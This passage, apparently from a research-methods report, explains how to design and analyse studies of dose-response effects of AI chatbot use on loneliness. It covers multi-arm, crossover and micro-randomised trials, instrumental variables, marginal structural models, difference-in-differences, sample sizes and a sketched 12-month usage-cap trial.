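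The same kind of selection affects the loneliness trial. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met the entry rules, which included being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People whose jobs depend on AI would be especially likely to refuse, and students with a deadline might too, like the participant in Oh and colleagues' study who would not have joined with a coding assignment due. The trial's results therefore describe people who can manage without AI for two weeks. Those who can't might gain more company by stopping, or they might spend the time working late, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

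Higher pay or a shorter break from AI might persuade some of these people to take part, though a shorter break would reveal less about long-run effects. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which nobody had to give up AI. The pilot randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone the same programming task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design removes the main reason to refuse and stops people choosing their own tasks, but it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

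## Which designs could show a dose-response relationship?

Zhao and colleagues compared a group that gave up AI for 14 days with a group that gave it up for one day, and curves of many shapes could fit their result. A third group that gave up AI for seven days would have narrowed the possibilities. Researchers need at least three doses, ideally assigned at random, to find the shape of a dose-response curve.

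### Assigning different amounts

A multi-arm trial randomly assigns each person one of several doses, such as 0, 20, 40 or 60 minutes of chatting a day for three months. If people keep to their doses, the average outcome in each arm estimates one point on the curve m(d). Each point shows what would happen if everyone like the participants used AI that much, but the trial doesn't test the doses in between. The 40-minute and 60-minute arms would differ whether harm began at 45 minutes or at 50, so that difference alone wouldn't show where it began. Each person gets only one dose, so the effects of one dose can't carry over into another.

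Researchers can also cross two features of exposure, which means assigning participants to every combination of them. The next table crosses minutes a day with number of days and shows an invented increase in loneliness for each combination.

| | For 10 days | For 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes a day | 0 points | 1 point |
| 60 minutes a day | 1 point | 6 points |

In a hypothetical example, Ana chats for an hour a day for ten days, Ben chats for ten minutes a day for sixty days, and each becomes 1 point lonelier. From those two results alone, a researcher might expect an hour a day for sixty days to add 2 points, but in this example it adds 6. Each group would need a test right after its last session as well as one on day 60, because the ten-day groups would have had longer to recover by day 60. The same design can test combinations of a chatbot's warmth and the number of sessions.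 Kirk and colleagues varied both but randomised only the warmth.

A usage cap sets a maximum instead of an exact amount. It can show what would happen if people had to stop after, say, 30 minutes a day. But a 30-minute cap changes nothing for someone who chats for 20 minutes a day, while it removes 10 minutes for someone who chats for 40 minutes and two and a half hours for someone who chats for three hours. If half the participants were already under the limit and the cap lowers loneliness by 2 points among the rest, the average effect is 1 point.

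### Giving each person more than one dose

In a crossover trial, everyone receives every dose, in random order. Half the participants might use a chatbot for a month and then go without it for a month, while the other half do the reverse. Each person is compared with themselves, so lasting differences between people matter much less and the trial needs fewer participants. Researchers usually leave a gap, called a washout, between the two periods so that the effects of the first can fade.

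If effects from the first period last into the second, they distort the comparison between the two. For example, if a month of AI use raises a loneliness score from 40 to 42 and half of that increase remains, the score in the second period includes 1 point left over from the first.

| Order | First period | Second period | AI minus no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then no AI | 42 | 41 | 1 |
| No AI, then AI | 40 | 42 | 2 |

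The average difference is 1.5 points, although the true effect is 2. Researchers could use only the first period, which is still a fair randomised comparison, but they would lose the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

Two weeks may be too short for a washout. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness was still lower two weeks after the break ended. At that point, people who had taken the longer break also felt more competent and more in control of their lives (0.18 standard deviations each), although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. A crossover trial with a two-week washout would have mixed these effects into its second period. No washout is long enough for learning, because someone who has learned to use Trio in the first month can't unlearn it for the second.

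Micro-randomised trials, a method that comes from health apps, change the dose much more often. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposes randomising each participant at hundreds or thousands of moments when an app could deliver a treatment, then measuring what happens soon afterwards. Sense2Stop, a trial to help people quit smoking, randomised participants every minute for ten days, according to *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023). That is up to 14,400 randomisations per person.

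For AI, software could flip a coin each evening to decide whether a companion chatbot suggests stopping after 20 minutes, and researchers could measure how long the person sleeps that night. With 200 people and 60 evenings, they would have 12,000 randomised evenings. Researchers can use this design to measure the immediate effect of one more session, reminder or warm reply, and to see whether that effect changes with the time of day or over the weeks of the trial.

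*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) calls the quantity these trials estimate a "causal excursion effect", because it compares brief departures from a person's course of treatment. Carry-over changes what this effect means, but doesn't bias it the way it biases a crossover trial. If reminders appear on half of all evenings and people start to ignore them, the trial estimates the effect of a reminder on someone who has already seen many. A trial with reminders on one evening in ten might find a larger effect. Neither trial would show what a year of reminders does to someone's sleep, because every participant gets a similar mix of evenings with and without reminders over the whole trial.

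### Randomising the encouragement instead of the use

People often won't stick to an assigned amount of AI use for long. In an encouragement design, researchers randomise something that makes AI use more likely, such as free access or a daily prompt, and let people decide how much to use it.

Let Z be 1 for people who get free access and 0 for everyone else, and let D be their weekly hours of use. In the simplest case, every extra hour adds β points of loneliness for everyone:

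Y = α + β × D + U

Here U stands for everything else that affects loneliness. Because a lottery decides who gets free access, U has the same average in both groups. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore removes α and U:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = β × ( E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] )

so

β = ( E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] ) / ( E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] ).

This is the instrumental-variable ratio, and Z is the instrument. If people with free access average 3.0 hours a week and a loneliness score of 40.6, and the others average 2.3 hours and 40.0, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86 points per hour.

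The key assumption is that the encouragement affects the outcome only through the amount of use. *Bridging Methodologies* (Girard and Guyonvarch, 2024) lists this "exclusion restriction" among the conditions the method needs. Randomisation doesn't guarantee it, and researchers can't test it fully. A free subscription might cheer people up or give them a better model. A daily message that says "your chatbot is here if you need it" might make someone feel less alone even if they never open the app. In each case, researchers using the ratio would wrongly attribute the change to hours of use.

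### Whose effect does the ratio measure?

An hour of AI rarely affects everyone equally, and the first hour may do something different from the tenth. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, worked out what the ratio means in that case. Write D₁ for the hours a person would use with free access and D₀ for the hours they would use without it. Then the ratio equals

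the sum over each hour j of ω(j) × E[Y(j) − Y(j − 1) | D₁ ≥ j > D₀],

where the weight ω(j) is proportional to the share of people whom free access moves from below j hours to j or more. The weights add up to 1.

The 0.86 in the example could have come from these three groups.

| Share of people | Weekly hours without free access | Weekly hours with it | Points of loneliness added |
|---|---|---|---|
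| 50% | 4.2 on average | The same | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 3 | 1 for the second hour, 2 for the third |

Free access moves 30% of people across the first hour, 20% across the second and 20% across the third, so the weights are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The ratio is (3/7) × 0 + (2/7) × 1 + (2/7) × 2 = 0.86, which doesn't describe any particular person. The heaviest users don't count towards it, because free access didn't change how much they used AI. This trial could show harm from the third hour but would provide no evidence about the fifth.

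Angrist and Imbens show the same pattern in data on schooling. American children born early in the year tended to be older when they started school, so they could legally drop out after slightly less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had 0.15 fewer years of schooling than those born in the last quarter, and their weekly wages were about 1.3% lower. Dividing the wage difference by the schooling difference gives a return of 8.9% per year of school. But the people whose schooling changed mostly had 8 to 12 years of it, so we can learn little from the estimate about the value of a college degree.

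The result also requires that free access never makes anyone use AI less. Researchers can't check this for each person, but they can check that the share of people using AI for at least a given number of hours is never lower in the encouraged group, as the requirement implies. If free access raised the share using AI for at least one hour but lowered the share using it for at least ten, some people must have cut down. The differences between the two groups' shares also give the weights, so a study can report which hours its estimate covers.

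Recording only whether people use AI, and not how much, makes the effect look too large. In the example, the share of people who use AI at all rises by 30 percentage points, so a researcher who recorded only that would estimate that using AI raises loneliness by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 points. But the people who started using AI because it was free became no lonelier. The whole 0.6-point increase came from people who already used AI and then used it more.

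Two encouragements can give different estimates and both be correct, because free access mostly changes how much light users use AI, while a daily cap changes how much heavy users do. Girard and Guyonvarch note that Angrist and Imbens urge researchers to repeat such estimates in varied settings to learn how far a result for one group applies to others. Randomising both free access and caps in the same population would cover more of the dose-response curve than randomising either alone.

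### When people choose their own dose

Without randomisation, researchers have to adjust for the fact that some people are more likely than others to use AI heavily. A propensity score is a person's probability of receiving a treatment, given their recorded characteristics. For a dose such as minutes of use, the generalised propensity score is the probability density of the dose the person actually took, given those characteristics. It is written f(a | l), where a is the dose and l is the person's recorded characteristics.

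Researchers can give each person the weight f(a) / f(a | l), where f(a) is how common that person's dose is in the whole sample and f(a | l) is how common it is among people with the same starting characteristics. Suppose half of a sample is lonely and chats for an average of 40 minutes a day, while the other half averages 20. In each half, the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A lonely person who chats for 40 minutes gets a weight of about 0.57 because that dose is typical of lonely people, while one who chats for only 20 minutes is unusual and gets about 4.2. After weighting, lonely people are no more likely than others to be heavy users, so loneliness at the start can't explain a difference in outcomes between doses.

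In *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) estimate f(a | l), the density of dose a given recorded characteristics l, with an ordinary regression of dose on those characteristics. They warn that when the dose is continuous, weights of 1/f(a | l) have infinite variance, so the numerator should be f(a), the overall density of the dose. Like other ways of adjusting for recorded characteristics, this method relies on the untestable assumption that nothing unrecorded affects both the dose and the outcome.

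### When loneliness drives later use

Over several months, loneliness can be both a result of AI use and a reason for more of it. Ordinary statistical adjustment for loneliness then fails, even if researchers measure it perfectly.

In a hypothetical study, 800 people flip a coin to decide whether to use a chatbot heavily or lightly for the first month. At the end of that month, 75% of the heavy users and 25% of the light users are lonely. In the second month, people choose how much to use it, and 75% of the lonely people use it heavily, compared with 25% of the others. The final loneliness score is 40 points, plus 10 for anyone who was lonely after the first month, plus 2 for heavy use in the second.

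Heavy use in both months truly adds 7 points compared with light use in both. Five of these points come from heavy use in the first month, which made an extra 50% of people lonely (0.5 × 10), and two come from heavy use in the second. The next table shows the 500 people who made the same choice in both months.

| Use in both months | Lonely after month 1 | People | Final score | Weight | People after weighting |
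|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | 225 | 52 | 0.83 | 187.5 |
| Heavy | No | 25 | 42 | 2.50 | 62.5 |
| Light | Yes | 25 | 50 | 2.50 | 62.5 |
| Light | No | 225 | 40 | 0.83 | 187.5 |

A simple comparison gives averages of 51 and 41, but this 10-point difference is too large because people who became lonely were more likely to keep using the chatbot heavily. Comparing only people who were equally lonely after the first month gives a difference of 2 points, which is too small because it leaves out the loneliness that the first month of use caused.

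A marginal structural model avoids both errors. It describes how the average outcome would change if everyone followed a given pattern of use, and researchers can estimate it by weighting people instead of holding loneliness fixed. For use A in month k, each person's weight is the product over all the months of

P(A in month k | earlier use) / P(A in month k | earlier use, earlier loneliness).

In a real study, the denominator would account for every recorded factor that affects both use and later loneliness. Here, the first month's fraction is 1 because a coin flip determined use that month. Of the people who used the chatbot heavily in the first month, 62.5% did so again, but among those who weren't lonely after that month, only 25% did. A person in this second group who continued heavy use therefore gets a weight of 0.625 / 0.25 = 2.5. After weighting, 75% of the heavy users and 25% of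 the light users had been lonely after the first month, which matches the shares among all first-month heavy and light users. The averages become 49.5 and 42.5, giving the correct difference of 7 points.

The wrong method can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an invented cohort of 15,000 people in which exposure in both periods lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. Ignoring the factor that comes between the two exposures makes exposure seem to raise the risk from 39% to 51%. Adjusting for that factor in the ordinary way gives a risk of 59% with or without exposure.

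Doctors create the same problem when they adjust a patient's medicine according to how the last dose worked. *Evaluating dose response from flexible dose clinical trials* calculated weights from each patient's previous dose, change in symptoms and side effects. A study of AI would need similar records before each change in use, so researchers would have to survey people frequently.

The method assumes that, at every point, people with the same recorded history choose their next dose for reasons unrelated to how they would fare. Robins and colleagues call this central assumption untestable. Priya started chatting more in March because her closest friend was leaving in June, so her case violates the assumption unless a survey asked about her friend. The method also needs some people at every dose for every history, a condition that *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal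 Structural Survival Models* sets out. If every lonely person in the example had used the chatbot heavily, there would have been no lonely light users to weight more heavily. Even in the table, 25 people are weighted to represent 62.5, and a few odd answers from such a group could change the result.

### Comparing changes between light and heavy users

Difference-in-differences compares changes in people's outcomes rather than their final outcomes. Suppose a university gives every student a chatbot in September. None of them had one before, and some never open it.

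| Weekly use from September | Change in loneliness by December | Change minus that of non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | – |
| 1 hour | +3 | 2 |
| 3 hours | +7 | 6 |

The last column shows the chatbot's effect on each group under the parallel trends assumption, which is that all three groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can test this assumption directly, though similar trends before September would make it more believable.

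It's tempting to conclude that the extra two hours added 4 points. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show why that doesn't follow. The three-hour users may be people whom chatbots affect more strongly. If one hour would have made them 5 points lonelier, the gap splits into

6 − 2 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 2).

The extra two hours added 1 point, and the other 3 points come from differences in who chose to use the chatbot heavily. Comparing the groups therefore gives the wrong dose-response slope, even though they had parallel trends without the chatbot.

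Comparing doses therefore requires a further assumption, which Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends. The average change in each dose group must equal the average change all users would have had at that dose. Data from before September can't test this assumption, because everyone's dose was zero then and no one had yet responded to the chatbot. Callaway and colleagues also describe a case in which everyone knows their own best dose and stops there. Heavy and light users could still show very different gains, and a line fitted to those gains would slope even though slightly more use would help nobody.

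Callaway and colleagues reanalysed a 1983 change in how Medicare, the US health programme for older people, paid hospitals. They found that the change raised hospitals' use of capital relative to labour by about 18%, one and a half times the standard regression's estimate. Increasing the dose had a large effect at low doses and a slightly negative effect at most others. In *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2026), the economist Fangzhou Yu shows that the standard regression blends the effect of being exposed at all with the effect of a larger dose, and recommends reporting the two separately. For AI, the first might show whether using a chatbot at all makes students lonelier, and the second whether an extra hour of use does.

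### How many people does a trial need?

For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where δ is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.1, about the size that Zhao and colleagues found, needs about 1,570 people per arm.

That assumes people follow their assignments. Suppose researchers assign 40 minutes a day to one group and none to the other, but the first averages 30 minutes and the second 10. The difference in use is then half the intended difference. If the effect is proportional to the dose, it falls to 0.05 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 6,270 people per arm. Halving the difference in use quadruples the number of people needed, so helping participants keep to their doses can cost less than recruiting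 more of them.

Finding the shape of a dose-response curve takes even more people. With three equally spaced doses and a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the lowest and the highest, the middle group would be 0.05 above the lowest if the effect is linear, and 0.10 above if it levels off by the middle dose. To tell these apart, researchers would have to detect a gap of 0.05 between the middle group and the midpoint of the other two, which takes about 4,700 people per arm, or 14,100 in total. A two-arm trial that only tests whether the highest dose differs from the lowest takes 3,140. In a trial that crosses minutes with days, testing whether the effect of minutes depends on the number of days takes four times as many people as testing for an equally large average effect of minutes.

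If Kirk and colleagues divided their 2,028 participants evenly between the five chatbots, comparing two chatbots with one measurement per person could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. They could detect curves in how engaging people found the chatbots partly because participants gave ratings after every conversation, 37,556 ratings in total. Loneliness questionnaires given before and after a trial provide much less information.

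Adjusting for people's starting scores cuts the required sample by 36% if those scores correlate at 0.6 with their final scores. A crossover trial, in which each person experiences both conditions, also needs fewer people. With the same correlation between periods, it could detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with about 630 people in total, as long as the effects of the first condition don't carry over into the second period.

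### What goes wrong over a year

People in control groups use AI anyway. Shen and Tamkin had this problem in a 35-minute task, and a year-long study would give people many more chances to use it. Telling people not to use AI may do little. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found 60 submissions in which people had used ChatGPT although the study's instructions clearly prohibited it, and all 60 were approved and paid. Blocking software works better on computers than on phones, but on both, people can still read AI answers in a search engine. Researchers therefore need to measure AI use in the control group as carefully as in the other groups.

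Participants also drop out. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89% of participants finished. If 11% left every month, only about a quarter would remain after a year, although the rate would probably slow once the least committed had gone. Zhao and colleagues heard from 442 of their 625 participants in a follow-up survey five weeks after the study began, and Zhang and colleagues kept 37% of their Character.AI users over a year. Yiu and Su (2020), in *Joint calibrated estimation of inverse probability of treatment and censoring weights*, describe how to calculate weights that account for both the doses people choose and dropout. The weights give more influence to people who stayed if they resemble those who left. They can't correct for events after a person's last survey, such as a break-up that made someone both lonelier and too busy to reply.

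Model updates are harder to avoid. If a company releases a warmer model in month six, every arm gets it at once, so the comparison between arms stays fair. But researchers can no longer tell whether a change in month seven came from longer use or from the new model. They can enrol people in stages, so that the update reaches some in their second month and others in their eighth. They could also run a fixed copy of an open model, though participants might find it outdated and switch to a better one.

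The last limit is ethical. If researchers suspect that three hours a day with a companion chatbot harms lonely people, they can't reasonably assign lonely people to do it for a year. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent for their month-long trial, and monitored participants throughout. A longer trial would also need a rule, set in advance, for stopping an arm if its participants are doing badly. Caps on use avoid much of the problem because they only reduce what people already do. But they can still deprive someone of support they rely on, and the effect of cutting down may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

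### A specimen 12-month trial

The trial sketched here asks whether reducing personal chatbot use makes people less lonely after a year.

One suitable trial would recruit adults who use chatbots for 40 to 60 minutes a day, as measured by software that logs their use of every major chatbot on their phones and computers. For the first four weeks, the software would log everyone's use without limiting it. People who dislike being logged could then leave before random assignment, so their departure couldn't make the groups different.

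The lottery would assign a third of the participants to carry on as usual, a third to a cap of 30 minutes a day and a third to a cap of 10 minutes. With usual use of about 50 minutes, the three doses would be evenly spaced. All three groups would receive the same pay for answering surveys, whether or not they kept to their caps. Anyone could lift their cap for a day if they had a deadline or a crisis. The software would record each time this happened, and the researchers would still count them in their original group.

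The main outcome would be loneliness at 12 months, and participants would also answer surveys in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. A random quarter of each group would answer only the first and last surveys, to show whether repeated questioning changes answers. Participants would also do a short writing or reasoning task without AI at the start and the end. Enrolment would take six months, so that any model update would reach people at different stages of the study. The caps would end after a year, and a survey three months later would show which effects remained.

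Suppose cutting use from 50 minutes to 10 would lower loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, but people switch to devices the software can't track, so the groups differ by only 70% of the intended amount. The trial would then need about 3,200 people per arm (1,570 / 0.7²). Adjusting for starting scores that correlate at 0.6 with the final ones reduces this to about 2,050. If 30% of participants drop out during the year, the researchers must recruit about 2,930 per arm, or about 8,800 across the three arms.

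The main analysis would compare the groups as the lottery assigned them. The researchers could then estimate the effect per minute by using the lottery as an instrument and dividing the difference in loneliness by the difference in logged minutes. Even with 8,800 people, they would have a good chance of showing that the amount of use matters but a poor chance of showing the shape of the dose-response curve. If the whole effect came from the first 20-minute reduction, detecting that pattern would take about three times as many participants. The results also wouldn't apply to people who use chatbots for three hours a day, to children or to new users.

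### What every study should report about exposure

A trial this large will be rare. Smaller studies can still add to the evidence if readers can tell how much exposure each one involved. Every study should therefore report:

- the dose the researchers assigned and the dose people received, in the same unit, with the spread in each group as well as the average
- session length, number of sessions, active days and the length of the whole period, because a total hides the pattern
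- whether the figures come from logs or from memory, and the exact rule for turning timestamps into minutes
- who decided how much each person used, and what the researchers did to encourage or limit it
- how long people had used AI before the study, and how much AI they used outside it, including in the control group
- what people used the AI for, and how much of the work they handed over if the study concerns skill
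- the name and version of the model, its instructions, whether it had memory, and the date of any update
- the time between each person's last session and the measurement of the outcome
- how many people left each group, when they left, and how much they had been using AI until then.
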